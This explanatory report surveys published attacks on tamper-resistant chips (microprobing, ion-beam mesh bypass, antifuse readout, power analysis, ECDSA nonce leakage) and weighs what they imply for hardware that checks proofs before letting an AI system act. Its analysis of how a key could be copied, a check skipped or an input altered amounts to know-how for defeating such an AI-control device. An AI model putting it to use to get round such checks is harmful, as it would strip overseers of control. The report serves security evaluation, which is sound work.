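# The attack record against tamper-resistant chips and what it implies for proof-checking hardware

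## What does tamper-resistant hardware promise, and what would proof-checking hardware need from it?

Tamper-resistant hardware is meant to keep its secrets and enforce its rules even when an opponent has physical possession of it. The practice is older than computing. Navies weighted their codebooks so they would sink when thrown overboard, and Russian one-time pads (sheets of random key for a single use) came on highly flammable cellulose nitrate. Opponents still captured keys in surprise attacks, so designers made the destruction automatic. Opening the case of some mechanical cipher machines erased the key settings. The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson tells this history in the *Tamper Resistance* chapter (2020) of his textbook *Security Engineering*. Electronic descendants of those machines are now in bank cards, phones, laptops, cash machines and data centres.

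Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed a further use for such hardware. A device would let an AI system act only after checking a mathematical proof that the action is safe. This safeguard depends on the device resisting attack by anyone who wants the action to go ahead. Several decades of attacks on existing devices are the best evidence of whether it could.

### The devices and what they guard

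The smallest device is the smart card, a complete computer on one chip. The chip measures at most about 25 square millimetres, since a larger one is more likely to break when the card bends. "Secure element" is the general name for a small chip, in a bank card or a phone, that is built to hold keys and run a little code under physical attack. A bank card protects its holder's account from thieves and crooked shop terminals, while a pay-TV card protects the broadcaster's keys from the subscriber, who keeps the card at home and has unlimited time to attack it.

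Anderson describes the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in a laptop or server as basically a smart-card chip with an added port. Some makers provide the same functions in firmware instead. The TPM stores keys, such as the one that unlocks an encrypted disk, and records what software the computer started. It is meant to protect against a thief who has the laptop and anyone who has altered the start-up software.

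A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a main processor. Intel's SGX and Arm's TrustZone are the best-known examples. Here the opponent is the machine's owner. For example, a company that rents a cloud server wants to compute on its data without the cloud provider being able to read it.

A hardware security module (HSM) is a whole computer in a robust metal enclosure that erases its keys when someone opens the lid. Banks adopted HSMs to keep their own programmers and maintenance staff from learning customers' PINs, and certificate authorities and cloud companies now keep high-value keys in them. Tens of thousands of HSMs are in use, compared with billions of single-chip devices. Anderson compares a $2,000 IBM module with a $2 smart card.

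Larger hardware is not always better protected. A TEE is part of a much larger chip than the one in a smart card, but it has no casing or tamper alarm of its own, and it shares the processor with the software it has to keep out.

Engineers mostly avoid the word "tamper-proof", though vendors like it. The ISO/IEC specification *Physical Security Attacks, Mitigation Techniques and Security Requirements* (2015) distinguishes several more modest properties. Tamper resistance makes access difficult, as a bank vault does. Tamper evidence lets a later inspection show that someone tried. Tamper response is the device's automatic reaction when its sensors detect an intrusion, which in practice means erasing its keys ("zeroisation").

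Response is the most demanding of these because it needs power. An HSM has a battery and can erase its keys at any time, but a smart card draws its power from the reader, so its sensor mesh detects nothing until the reader powers the card. Alarms also go off by mistake. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C, so a module that erases itself when frozen may be unusable after being shipped by air. Anderson's group has bought modules on eBay that arrived dead.

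### Attackers and attacks

Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, sorted attackers into three classes, which they took from a 1991 article by IBM engineers:

- Class I, clever outsiders, are intelligent but may know little about the system. They have moderately sophisticated equipment and tend to exploit a weakness that already exists.
- Class II, knowledgeable insiders, have specialised training, potential access to most of the system and often very good instruments.
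- Class III, funded organisations, can assemble teams of specialists, analyse a system in depth and design new attacks with the most advanced tools. They may recruit insiders.

The classes once corresponded roughly to equipment. According to USENIX's summary of the *Tamper Resistance* talk, an attacker with $50,000 could afford a microprobing workstation. Microprobing means touching the wires inside an opened chip with fine needles to read or drive signals. The summary associated focused ion beams (FIBs), machines that cut and deposit material on a chip at sub-micrometre scale, with budgets of up to $1 million. By 2020 Anderson considered the scheme "a bit dated", because outsiders can rent a FIB for about a hundred dollars an hour and university teams do work that once took a national laboratory. The classes are still useful for describing skill and patience, but cost needs its own scoring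 because they are a poor guide to it.

An attacker's access matters as much as skill. Anderson and Kuhn say the critical question is always whether the opponent can be alone with the device. Their example is an early bank security module whose alarm circuit a service engineer could disable on one visit, then take the keys on the next. Banks accepted this risk because they kept the modules in a supervised computer room and controlled the visits. Without that supervision, a device is much less secure. After reading a draft of their paper, a senior official of a military agency told them that nobody can keep a chip's contents from a capable, motivated opponent, and that a designer can at most impose cost and delay.

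The only packages Anderson and Kuhn knew of that were designed to withstand a funded organisation with unsupervised access came from nuclear arms control. One was a seismic sensor for verifying a test-ban treaty. Engineers fixed it in a steel tube, lowered the tube into a drill hole and filled the hole with concrete, so that the seismometers would probably register any tampering. Random inspections provided a further check. This precedent suggests that it would be hard to protect a chip on a circuit board to the same standard.

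Researchers classify attacks by how far the attacker goes into the chip. The literature had two categories until Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge added a third between them in *Semi-Invasive Attacks* (2001).

A non-invasive attack leaves the chip's package closed. The attacker may measure a side channel, an unintended signal such as timing, power use or radio emission that depends on a secret. Or he may use fault injection, which disturbs the running chip, for instance with a brief dip in voltage, to make it compute wrongly. Such attacks need detailed knowledge of the chip and its software, but they are cheap to repeat once worked out. The owner may also never learn that a key has been stolen, and so never cancel it.

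An invasive attack opens the package and also breaks through the passivation layer, the thin glassy coat over the circuit, to reach the wires. Microprobing and FIB work are invasive attacks. They take hours or weeks in a specialised laboratory and destroy the package.

A semi-invasive attack opens the package but leaves the protective layer on the chip's surface intact. The attacker works through that layer with laser light, other radiation or electromagnetic fields. *Hardware security of silicon chips* (Skorobogatov, 2010) classes non-invasive attacks as low-cost, semi-invasive attacks as affordable and invasive attacks as expensive.

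None of this covers an opponent who sends commands through the device's normal interface and finds one that its programmers did not think through. Anderson reports that most successful attacks on high-end HSMs have been logical attacks of this kind.

### What a certificate means

Buyers cannot test a chip themselves, so they rely on certificates, mostly under two schemes. HSMs are usually certified under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, and smart cards under the Common Criteria, an international scheme.

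FIPS 140-3, the current version, took effect in September 2019 and has four levels. It does not set out the requirements itself; as NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* explains, it refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, in the 2012 edition. (ISO/IEC (2025) has since revised that standard and kept the four levels.) The testing laboratory atsec (2019) summarised the requirements, of which these bear on physical attack:

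| Level | Physical security | Non-invasive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | Maker documents its countermeasures |
| 2 | Tamper evidence; opaque covering | Maker documents its countermeasures |
| 3 | Tamper detection and response on covers and doors; strong enclosure or coating; protection from direct probing | Countermeasures undergo testing |
| 4 | Tamper detection and response around the whole module; protection against abnormal operating conditions; fault-injection mitigation | Countermeasures undergo testing |

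The step from level 3 to level 4 is much larger than one level, because the US standard adopted the first three of six levels that IBM engineers had proposed and made the sixth its level 4. Many of the better commercial products fell between levels 3 and 4. Anderson writes that a Swiss army knife can sometimes defeat level 3 protection. NIST's *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009), a retired draft of the standard, described only level 4 modules as useful in physically unprotected places. The table lists fault-injection mitigation as a physical requirement only at level 4.

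The Common Criteria grade a product by evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means the evaluators examined the design and its development more thoroughly. The product is not necessarily harder to break, because the evaluators test it against a stated set of claims, often a standard list for that type of product called a "protection profile", and vendors lobby over which list applies.

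Under both schemes, a certificate's value depends on what it covers. IBM's 4758, the first commercial HSM to reach the top FIPS level, was certified for its hardware only, and Anderson's group found exploitable flaws in the software that most banks ran on it. Conversely, one smart card had a level 6 Common Criteria evaluation that covered its operating system, but the chip underneath had no real defence against microprobing. Vendors can also shop around for a lenient laboratory. Certificates go out of date as well. NIST scheduled the remaining certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, to move to its historical list in September 2026. In July of that year FedRAMP, the US programme that vets cloud services for federal use, counted 285 modules under review for the new version and another 234 in laboratory testing.

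### A device that acts only on a proof

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, start from the fact that finding a mathematical proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical. The verifier for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, is about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. However clever an AI system is, it cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement. People could therefore let an untrusted system write both a program and the proof that the program obeys a rule, provided that the system has no influence over the checker.

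Tegmark and Omohundro call the hardware part of the plan a provable contract, meaning secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal specification before an action takes place. Their examples include graphics processors that run only code with a proof attached, and drones and DNA synthesisers with similar restrictions. They claim that breaking such a contract would be "provably physically impossible".

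That claim is stronger than the rest of the paper supports. Attackers work on the physical device, which may differ from the mathematical model that a proof covers. The authors acknowledge this problem in a closing list of research challenges. They write that the core of security "rests on the hardware that checks proofs", ask for formal models that would prove that every physically possible attack is detected, and name the errors in approximating a physical system as a computation as a key difficulty. As existing technology they point to Apple's Secure Enclave, Intel's SGX and chips that erase their keys under attack. For now, proof checking would therefore depend on the same kind of hardware whose weaknesses Anderson and his colleagues spent decades cataloguing.

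Suppose a laboratory's AI system wants a DNA synthesiser to print a sequence. It sends a request *a* and a proof *p* to a proof-checking device, which holds a rule *R*, a proof checker and a secret signing key *k*. The device runs the checker on *R*, *a* and *p*, and if the checker accepts, it signs *a* with *k*. The synthesiser has the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them, and it prints *a* only if the signature is valid.

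The designers want to be able to reason backwards, from the fact that the synthesiser printed *a* to the conclusion that *a* was harmless. That takes four inferences, and each can fail:

1. *The signature is valid, so the device made it.* This fails if someone has copied the signing key.
2. *The device signed, so its checker accepted.* This fails if a disturbance made the device skip the check or ignore the result.
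3. *The checker accepted, so the request that the device signed obeys the rule that the designers installed.* This fails if someone altered the request, the rule or the checker's working memory along the way.
4. *The request obeys the rule, so it is harmless.* This fails if the rule itself is wrong.

Mathematics supports only the third inference. If a sound checker ran undisturbed on the true *R* and the true *a*, its acceptance proves that *a* obeys *R*. Whether it ran undisturbed, and on which inputs, depends on the chip. A correct proof therefore does not prevent someone from copying a key, skipping the check or altering an input.

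An attacker who has copied the key no longer needs the device and can sign permissions on any computer without a proof. Tamper response exists mainly to prevent this, and it suits a proof checker rather well, because a device that has erased its key can approve nothing. However, an opponent can shut down whatever the device controls by triggering the tamper response, a denial-of-service risk that Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge.

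An attacker can make a device skip a check without extracting its secret, and erasing the secret helps only if a sensor detects the disturbance. Anderson and Kuhn observed in 1996 that corrupting a single instruction can defeat a check of a password or of access rights. A proof check may take millions of steps, but it also ends in a yes or no that the device acts on, and a deeper proof does not make that last step harder to disturb. Designers can make the attack harder by repeating the test and comparing results, but only experiments can show how much harder. The synthesiser has the same weakness because it makes its own yes-or-no decision about the signature.

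People have long complained that signing devices can be given altered input. Anderson imagines a computer that displays a $67.99 book order while sending the smart card a request to remortgage the owner's house. The card signs correctly, and the owner is worse off than with no card. Proof-checking hardware would have the same problem if its rule or data were stored in memory outside the protected chip, or if the proof depended on measurements. Tegmark and Omohundro note that someone might hack a single video camera, and suggest using several sensors so that a device can compare their readings.

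A wrong rule can let something dangerous through without any attack on the hardware, so the record of broken chips provides no evidence about this kind of failure. If *R* forbids a list of known dangerous sequences, a dangerous sequence missing from the list will pass with a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would have humans write the specifications, with help from AI. They concede that a requirement like "don't drive humanity extinct" is far harder to formalise than one about login credentials.

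Proof checking has one advantage over most of what HSMs and smart cards do, because the signing key is the only thing in the example that has to stay secret. The rule, the request and the proof can all be public, so several devices can repeat the same check and the synthesiser can require several signatures. Anderson points out that replication with voting can sometimes replace tamper resistance in a system that needs only integrity and availability. Replication would help little if every device were of the same make, since an attack developed on one might then work on all.

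This report therefore judges each attack by whether it would copy the key, skip the check or alter the input, and by how much it would cost someone with sole possession of the device. A state that meant to run a forbidden AI system would very likely own the building that housed the device, which would make it a class III attacker with unsupervised access. Researchers disagree about whether a highly capable AI would be an even more dangerous attacker.

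## How do attackers read secrets by opening a chip?

Pay-TV pirates developed many of the techniques for opening chips. From about 1994 they reverse-engineered almost every type of smart card that European broadcasters used, and they sold clone cards that let viewers decrypt channels without paying the broadcaster. *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (Kömmerling and Kuhn, 1999) described how these attacks worked and what they cost.

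An invasive attacker can start with very little knowledge of the target, because much the same techniques work on many products. The work is slow, but it often leads to a faster attack. Kömmerling and Kuhn repeatedly saw pirates open one card to learn how it worked, then design a cheap non-invasive attack on all the others. *CRESS* (2026), a system for rating hardware attacks, includes a similar case in which researchers took one chip apart to locate the relevant circuits. Knowing those locations, along with some knowledge of the cipher's timing, made a laser attack on a second chip several hundred times faster.

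### From the package to the bus

The attacker first removes the package by using acid to dissolve the resin around the chip. The acid leaves the silicon working, so the attacker can then wire the bare chip into a test package and run it while it is exposed.

The attacker next maps the chip by stripping more samples of it layer by layer and photographing each layer through a microscope. Kömmerling and Kuhn joined such photographs into mosaics several metres across. On a processor of standard design, the attacker only has to find the bus (the wires that carry data between the memory and the processor), not understand the whole circuit. Some makers scrambled their buses, but most of the schemes Kömmerling and Kuhn saw only changed the order of the wires, which was easy to see in the photographs. Proprietary encryption circuits delayed the pirates longer, because they had to reconstruct several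 thousand transistors.

The glassy passivation layer still covers the bus, but the attacker can cut a hole in it over a single wire with a laser and lower in a tungsten needle with a tip finer than 0.1 micrometres. A complete microprobing station cost tens of thousands of dollars in 1999, though Kömmerling and Kuhn thought a patient buyer could assemble one from second-hand equipment for less than $10,000.

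### How one needle can copy a whole memory

A smart card's bus usually had more than 20 lines, too many to probe at once. But a processor normally performs the same steps when given the same input, so an attacker can repeat one transaction many times, record a few lines on each run and combine the recordings.

A counter that made every transaction different would prevent this, but pay-TV cards could not use one because their memory would have failed too quickly. Some cards handled more than a thousand exchanges an hour, and their memory cells wore out after 10,000 to a million writes, so even the best cells would have lasted about six weeks of continuous viewing.

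Listening is also limited to the data that the card's software fetches. Some bank cards read their critical keys only after confirming that they were connected to a real cash machine. Pay-TV cards held spare keys that the processor did not read until the broadcaster sent a signed message.

Attackers got around this by making the processor fetch everything in memory. Every processor has a program counter, a register that holds the address of the next instruction. The counter goes up by one after each simple instruction, and only jumps change it in any other way. If an attacker disables jumps, for instance by cutting a particular wire in the circuit that decodes instructions, the counter runs through the addresses in order and the memory puts the contents of each one on the bus.

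Because this sequence is the same on every run, the attacker can read the whole memory with one needle. With the needle on one data line, a full run gives one bit of every byte, in address order. The attacker then moves the needle to the next line and repeats the run, until eight runs have given all eight bits of every byte. According to the slides for Kömmerling and Kuhn's talk, disabling the jumps also took only one probe on many smart-card processors.

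Some programmers had made even this unnecessary by having their cards compute a checksum over the whole memory after every reset. The checksum was meant as a precaution against tampering, but computing it sent every byte along the bus.

Kömmerling and Kuhn proposed a processor whose program counter could not cover the whole memory. The processor would halt after 127 bytes without a jump, and no simple alteration to the chip would change that. They expected attackers to respond by making the program's own loops run longer, so that they read out more memory than intended.

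The owner of proof-checking hardware might not need any of these tricks. A device that signs approvals has to use its key for each one, so the owner could repeatedly submit one harmless request with a valid proof and record the key as the device fetched it. To prevent this, the designers would have to keep the key off every wire that a needle could reach. Needles can also force a signal onto a wire, so an attacker could try to make the device skip the check or alter its input.

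### Ion beams against sensor meshes

The cards that Kömmerling and Kuhn opened had features of 0.5 to 1 micrometre and two layers of metal wiring. They expected later cards, with finer wires under more layers, to require a focused ion beam machine. This machine fires gallium ions at the chip to knock material away and can drill holes up to 12 times as deep as they are wide. If the operator adds a suitable gas, the beam deposits metal instead. An attacker can drill down to a buried wire, fill the hole with metal and build a pad on the surface that is large enough for a needle.

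Factories test each chip through special circuits that give easy access to the bus, then blow a fuse to disable them. Attackers have also used the ion beam to reconnect these fuses and read out the entire memory through the test circuits. In 1999 an ion-beam machine cost less than half a million dollars, more than a hundred organisations had one, and companies rented out time on them for a few hundred dollars an hour.

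The main defence against needles is a sensor mesh, a top layer of fine wires that the chip monitors for cuts and short circuits. Kömmerling and Kuhn considered it "one of the more effective annoyances" for an attacker, but they found surprising mistakes in products on sale. On one chip, the ST16SF48A, the bus extended several micrometres beyond the edge of the mesh. Some mesh lines had no function, so an attacker could safely cut them. The worst flaw was that a breach only set a warning flag and left the erasing to the card's software, which cannot act once an attacker has stopped the processor from running it normally.

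An attacker with an ion beam can defeat even a mesh without these flaws. The attacker can drill a hole narrow enough to pass between the mesh wires, or cut a window in the mesh and reconnect the cut wires around it. Kömmerling and Kuhn also found that sensors for light and for removal of the passivation layer were of little use, because attackers could easily bypass them. An attacker can also disable a smart card's erasing circuit before switching the card on. Kömmerling and Kuhn concluded that there was no really effective short-term protection against a carefully planned attack with an ion beam, and they recommended larger modules with battery-powered memory for strong tamper resistance.

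### Tarnovsky and the Infineon chip

Chip makers had added more defences by February 2010, when Christopher Tarnovsky, a former US Army computer-security specialist, described how he had broken a chip from Infineon's SLE66 family. Infineon was the leading maker of TPMs, and satellite TV equipment and Xbox 360 accessories used related chips.

In his talk slides, *Deconstructing a ‘Secure’ Processor*, Tarnovsky (2010) wrote that an attacker should expect such chips to have features smaller than 220 nanometres, at least four layers of metal, an internal clock that runs independently of the external one, encrypted memory and possibly a mesh.

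He bought chips in bulk for pennies apiece and dissolved their packages with off-the-shelf chemicals. He then photographed the layers and stacked the images in Photoshop to plan a route through an intact chip. According to Redmondmag's *Black Hat* report, breaking the mesh's circuits would have disabled the chip, so he mapped them, bridged them and punched holes 3 micrometres across in the area the bridges had made safe. The chip also had light sensors, and he had to work out how to avoid traps in its software.

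A processor cannot execute an encrypted instruction, so instructions have to travel unencrypted somewhere inside the core. Tarnovsky placed his needles there, and he said that he could read all the keys and secrets on the chip. He did not have to break the memory encryption. Guessing it would have been hopeless, because, as *How microprobing can attack encrypted memory* (Skorobogatov, 2017) shows, there are more than 10⁵⁰⁶ ways to scramble the values on a bus only eight bits wide.

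Redmondmag and CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked* report that Tarnovsky's project took six months, while Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*, says about nine. He attributed the length mostly to his own learning. He estimated that the reverse engineering would cost about $200,000 commercially. Once he had the method, another chip took him six or seven hours. He paid $350 an hour for microscope time, so each further chip would have cost at most about $2,450 in machine time, plus any chips and needles he ruined.

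Tarnovsky said Infineon first told him that his attack was impossible, then stopped replying after he sent a video and code. The company told the press that it had known from its own testing that this kind of attack was possible, and that independent tests had found that it took so much skill that few users were at risk. "The risk is manageable, and you are just attacking one computer," said Joerg Borchert, a vice president at Infineon. The Trusted Computing Group, which sets the TPM standard, replied that it had never claimed physical attacks were impossible given enough time, equipment, know-how and money.

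Borchert's argument is fair for laptops, since a thief has to open a new chip for each laptop, but it is much weaker when the chip's holder is also its opponent. Kömmerling and Kuhn had drawn the same distinction. The owner of a bank card would probably notice an invasive attack and cancel the key, but in copyright enforcement, they wrote, a whole system can collapse once attackers have opened a few cards. Proof-checking hardware in a building that its opponent owns is more like a pay-TV card than a bank card, because nobody on the defenders' side would be there to notice an attack. If a synthesiser accepted approvals from one device, an attacker would only have to open that device to forge them.

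Certification does not necessarily cover invasive attacks. In the talk *Advanced IC Reverse Engineering Techniques*, Thomas (2015), a specialist in invasive analysis, said that evaluators leave these attacks out mainly because they require such extensive resources. That reason offers little reassurance against a state, which could have those resources.

### Reading a memory that is switched off

Tarnovsky needed the chip to be running, so its sensors and traps could still work. A more recent attack reads the key from an unpowered chip.

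Many chips store keys in antifuses, memory cells that the owner can write only once. An antifuse consists of two conductors separated by an insulator that can be about a nanometre thick. To store a 1, the chip applies enough voltage to puncture the insulator, and an intact insulator represents a 0. A scanning electron microscope cannot resolve the puncture, so manufacturers promoted antifuses as especially secure. Skorobogatov had also written that identifying their state was virtually impossible. Attackers could cut out each cell and examine it in a more powerful microscope, but at several thousand dollars a bit, reading a 256-bit key would have cost more than half a million dollars.

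Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, avoided this expense by looking for the effect of the puncture. They work for the security company IOActive, and their target was the RP2350, a cheap microcontroller for which Raspberry Pi had offered a prize to anyone who could extract a hidden key. (Other researchers broke the same chip by disturbing it while it ran.)

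The team polished the chip down to the metal contacts of the memory cells and scanned them with a weak ion beam, which leaves a positive charge on them. The charge drains away if the cell's insulator has been punctured, so the contact looks bright, and stays if the insulator is intact, so the contact looks dark. Failure analysts call this passive voltage contrast. After the initial preparation, the team imaged a block of 4,096 bits in about an hour. Working out which spot belonged to which address took two test chips and about three days.

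*RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025), the company's white paper, estimates that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks for all the first-time work and one to two days for each further chip. According to the paper, an ion-beam machine costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university laboratory rents one out for about $200 an hour, or two to three times that with an operator.

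The image shows only the logical OR of each pair of neighbouring cells, because the two share a contact that looks bright if either holds a 1. When the neighbouring cells are blank, as they often will be, the attacker gets the complete key. Owners can defend against this by storing the opposite of each key bit in the neighbouring cell, so that every contact looks bright. The team expects that an attacker could defeat this defence by grounding one row of cells with the ion beam, but had not tested it. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* lists the weakness as unfixed in the revised chip and stresses that reading the memory came "at significant expense".

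The RP2350 is a general-purpose microcontroller, not a secure element, so breaking it is less impressive than breaking the Infineon chip. But a secure element's mesh would have done little to help, because the attacker polishes it away while the chip is unpowered. A tamper response can protect a key from this attack only if it has its own power supply and acts before the chip stops working, or if the key is in memory that loses its contents without power. Zonenberg and colleagues advise designers to encrypt stored secrets with a circuit hidden among the chip's other logic or, better still, to avoid storing valuable long-lived secrets, for example by giving every device its own key. For a proof checker, separate keys would limit the damage only if the synthesiser could find out which key had been stolen.

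Physical damage does not reliably destroy stored data either. Skorobogatov and Vertal (2026), in *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM*, examined a memory chip from a van's airbag controller after an electrical surge had burned a hole in its package and vaporised some of its silicon. They removed the silicon from the back and imaged the charge in each cell with an electron microscope. They recovered all 16 kilobytes and used the chip's error-correction codes to confirm that every bit was correct. A tamper response that only burned out a chip's wiring might leave the key readable in the same way.

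### Entry from the back

A mesh covers only the front of a chip, where the wiring is. Kömmerling and Kuhn warned in 1999 that an attacker could thin the silicon from behind. Because infrared light passes through silicon, the attacker could then use it to find individual transistors and reach them with an ion beam. They thought pirates had probably not done this yet.

Modern flip-chip packages make this easier because the chip lies face down, which leaves its back accessible. *Chypnosis* (2025) demonstrated this on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure after manufacture. The attack involved scanning a laser across the back of the chip, which had 28-nanometre features, and inferring the stored values from the reflected light.

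To keep those values from changing, they lowered the supply voltage so fast that the chip's clock stopped. The circuits that should have erased the secrets needed the clock, so they never finished, and the secrets stayed in memory. *NonSense* (Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an alarm alone does not establish protection, because the response must also finish before the attacker does. An erasing circuit that works without the clock would remove this weakness, but it would still depend on the supply voltage.

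They also tested how sensors age. After 535 hours of heat and raised voltage, the normal reading of one voltage-sensitive sensor had dropped by 44%. A built-in temperature sensor on the same chip gave no valid readings from hour 36 onward, and it raised no alarm. The team did not attack the aged chip, but a proof checker might have to resist tampering for years, and its owner would control its temperature.

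*FEAL*, a conference paper from October 2026, describes using a laser to read a chip's instructions as they execute and reconstructing from them what the firmware does.

### Have smaller features made chips harder to open?

Smaller features have made it much harder to reconstruct a whole circuit. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering. Most of those that opened chips and named the manufacturing process dealt with features of 180 to 28 nanometres, which the industry introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four covered the next generation of transistors, at 22 nanometres or below, and none covered the generation after that, which arrived in about 2022. Skorobogatov and Vertal, who studied a memory chip with 130-nanometre features, expect smaller features to need more sophisticated preparation and imaging.

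An attacker can steal a key without working out the whole circuit. Zonenberg and colleagues needed only the memory, which stands out on any chip because of its regular structure, and they read a 40-nanometre chip after one or two weeks of preparation. Tarnovsky had needed six months or more for an older chip. The two attacks are not directly comparable, because Tarnovsky had to get past a mesh and keep the chip working, but they show that finer features alone do not guarantee that an attack will take longer. Time on the main tool, an ion beam, has not become more expensive either. It cost a few hundred dollars an hour in 1999 and about $200 in 2025.

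There is little public evidence about attacks on the newest chips, perhaps because few researchers can afford the equipment. Karadağ and colleagues report that the best equipment costs millions of dollars and that the field's practical uses are mainly in national security and supply-chain checks. The shortage of published attacks on chips below 22 nanometres is therefore decent evidence that universities find such chips difficult. It is much weaker evidence that a state would, because a state can buy the equipment, destroy as many samples as it needs to and keep the results secret.

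## How do timing, power use and radio emissions reveal keys?

An attacker can often extract a key without touching a chip's wires, because the chip's timing, power use and radio emissions all depend on the numbers it is processing. The cryptographer Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that timing alone can be enough. A simple RSA program goes through the private key bit by bit, squaring a number at every bit and doing an extra multiplication only where the bit is 1, so the key affects how long the calculation takes. An attacker who times many calculations on different inputs can work out the bits one after another. Programmers can prevent this by making every run take the same time, but they do not always manage it. The TPM-Fail attack later recovered signing keys from TPMs by timing alone.

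In 1999 Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun showed that power use reveals much more than timing does. Timing a calculation yields a single number, while a power trace, a recording of the current the chip draws, can contain millions of measurements and shows the chip's activity from moment to moment.

### Why power use depends on the data

Nearly all chips use CMOS circuits, which draw most of their current when a wire switches between 0 and 1. *Introduction to Differential Power Analysis With Correlation Coefficients* (Buček and Novotný, 2014) explains that power use therefore depends both on how busy the circuit is and on the values in the computation. Suppose the eight wires of a bus all start at 0. The chip has to charge one wire to send the byte 10000000 and four to send 11100010. Engineers call the number of 1s in a value its Hamming weight, and as a first approximation, power use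 rises in proportion to it. If the wires still hold an earlier value, the number of wires that change is a better guide to power use.

The same currents produce a weak electromagnetic field. A tiny coil held over the chip picks up mainly the field from the circuits beneath it, whereas the supply line carries the combined current of the whole chip. An attacker can analyse either signal in the same way.

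### Guessing a key one byte at a time

The standard cipher AES commonly uses a 128-bit key. Nobody could try all 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible keys. But AES begins by treating the 16 bytes of the key separately. It combines each byte *x* of the message with one byte of the key by exclusive-or (written ⊕), which flips the bits of *x* wherever the key byte has a 1. It then looks up the result in a fixed, public table *S*. Each output depends on only eight bits of the key, so there are 256 possibilities to consider.

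The attacker records a power trace for each of many known messages. For every guess *g* at the key byte, the attacker calculates *S*(*x* ⊕ *g*) for each message and counts the 1s. This gives a list of predicted Hamming weights, which the attacker compares with the measured power using the correlation coefficient:

*r* = Σ(*Xᵢ* − *X̄*)(*Yᵢ* − *Ȳ*) / √[Σ(*Xᵢ* − *X̄*)² · Σ(*Yᵢ* − *Ȳ*)²]

Here *Xᵢ* is the power at one moment in trace *i*, *Yᵢ* is the predicted Hamming weight for that trace, and *X̄* and *Ȳ* are the averages. The attacker repeats the comparison for each moment in the traces, since the chip uses the value only briefly. The guess with the strongest correlation is probably correct.

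The table helps the attacker because it scrambles its input thoroughly. If the message byte is 58, a guess of 0 gives a predicted output of 10000000, which has one 1, and a guess of 1 gives 11100010, which has four. A guess that is wrong by one bit therefore leads to quite different predictions from the right one, and over many messages only the right guess's predictions keep matching the measurements.

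Finding the whole key takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. *Leverage the Average* (2022) gives the same count. The attacker can reuse the same traces for all 16 bytes. A longer key offers little protection, because the work grows only in proportion to the number of bytes.

This method is correlation power analysis, which the survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) credits to Brier and colleagues. In the original version, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun predicted a single bit, sorted the traces into two groups by that bit and compared the groups' averages. According to UNSW's *Week 4* lecture notes, a single bit gives a limited signal, and correlation improves on it by using several bits at once.

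### How many traces an attacker needs

The number of traces depends on how strongly the power follows the prediction. Let ρ be the true correlation for the right guess, and assume that it is close to zero for a wrong one. With *n* traces, each measured correlation varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*, so the difference between two of them varies by about √(2/*n*). For the right guess to beat a given wrong one with 99.99% probability, ρ has to be at least 3.72 times that amount:

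ρ ≥ 3.72 × √(2/*n*), and therefore *n* ≥ 2 × 3.72² / ρ² ≈ 28/ρ²

*Power Analysis Attacks*, a textbook by Mangard, Oswald and Popp, gives a rule of thumb by which a correlation of 0.1 requires about 2,800 traces. The 2025 survey describes an attack that recovered a full AES key from an FPGA with 1,500 traces, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.14 under this rule.

By the same rule, noise is a weak defence on its own, because halving the correlation only makes the attacker collect four times as many traces. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the number to 28 million, but a chip that encrypts a thousand blocks a second would produce that many in less than eight hours. An owner attacking their own chip could leave the equipment running that long, though a thief with only a few minutes might have to give up. Masking is a more ambitious defence that splits each secret value into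 random shares, so that no single measured value depends on the secret.

### Why signatures are fragile

A proof checker's most sensitive operation is signing. Many secure elements sign with ECDSA, an algorithm based on elliptic curves. For each signature the device picks a fresh random secret *u*, called a nonce, and derives from it the first half of the signature, *r*. The second half is

*s* = *u*⁻¹(*h* + *rk*) mod *N*

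where *k* is the signing key, *h* is a hash (a short fingerprint) of the message, and *N* is a public constant. Anyone who sees the message and its signature knows everything in this equation except *u* and *k*. An attacker who learns the nonce of a single signature can therefore rearrange it to get the key:

*k* = *r*⁻¹(*us* − *h*) mod *N*

Designers have to protect the nonce as carefully as the key, in every calculation that uses it. An attacker who learns even a few bits of each of many nonces can combine them to recover the key. NinjaLab, a security laboratory, used leaked nonces to extract keys from chips made by two of the largest manufacturers of secure elements.

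### The NXP chip in Google's Titan key

*A Side Journey to Titan* (Lomné and Roche, 2021) reports the cloning of a Google Titan Security Key, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove their identity when they log in. Google had said that the key's secure element, made by NXP, was "designed to resist physical attacks". According to the paper, Lomné and Roche attended a conference talk by a Google researcher in September 2018 and asked afterward whether his team had tried its own side-channel methods on the key. They got no clear answer, but they received a free sample.

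The Titan never reveals its signing keys, even to its owner, so the researchers could not check their guesses against a known key. They therefore bought an NXP smart card that let them load their own keys and appeared to use the same cryptographic software. The card could also verify signatures, which NXP had protected less because verification involves no secrets. The researchers used verification to work out how the signing software was organised.

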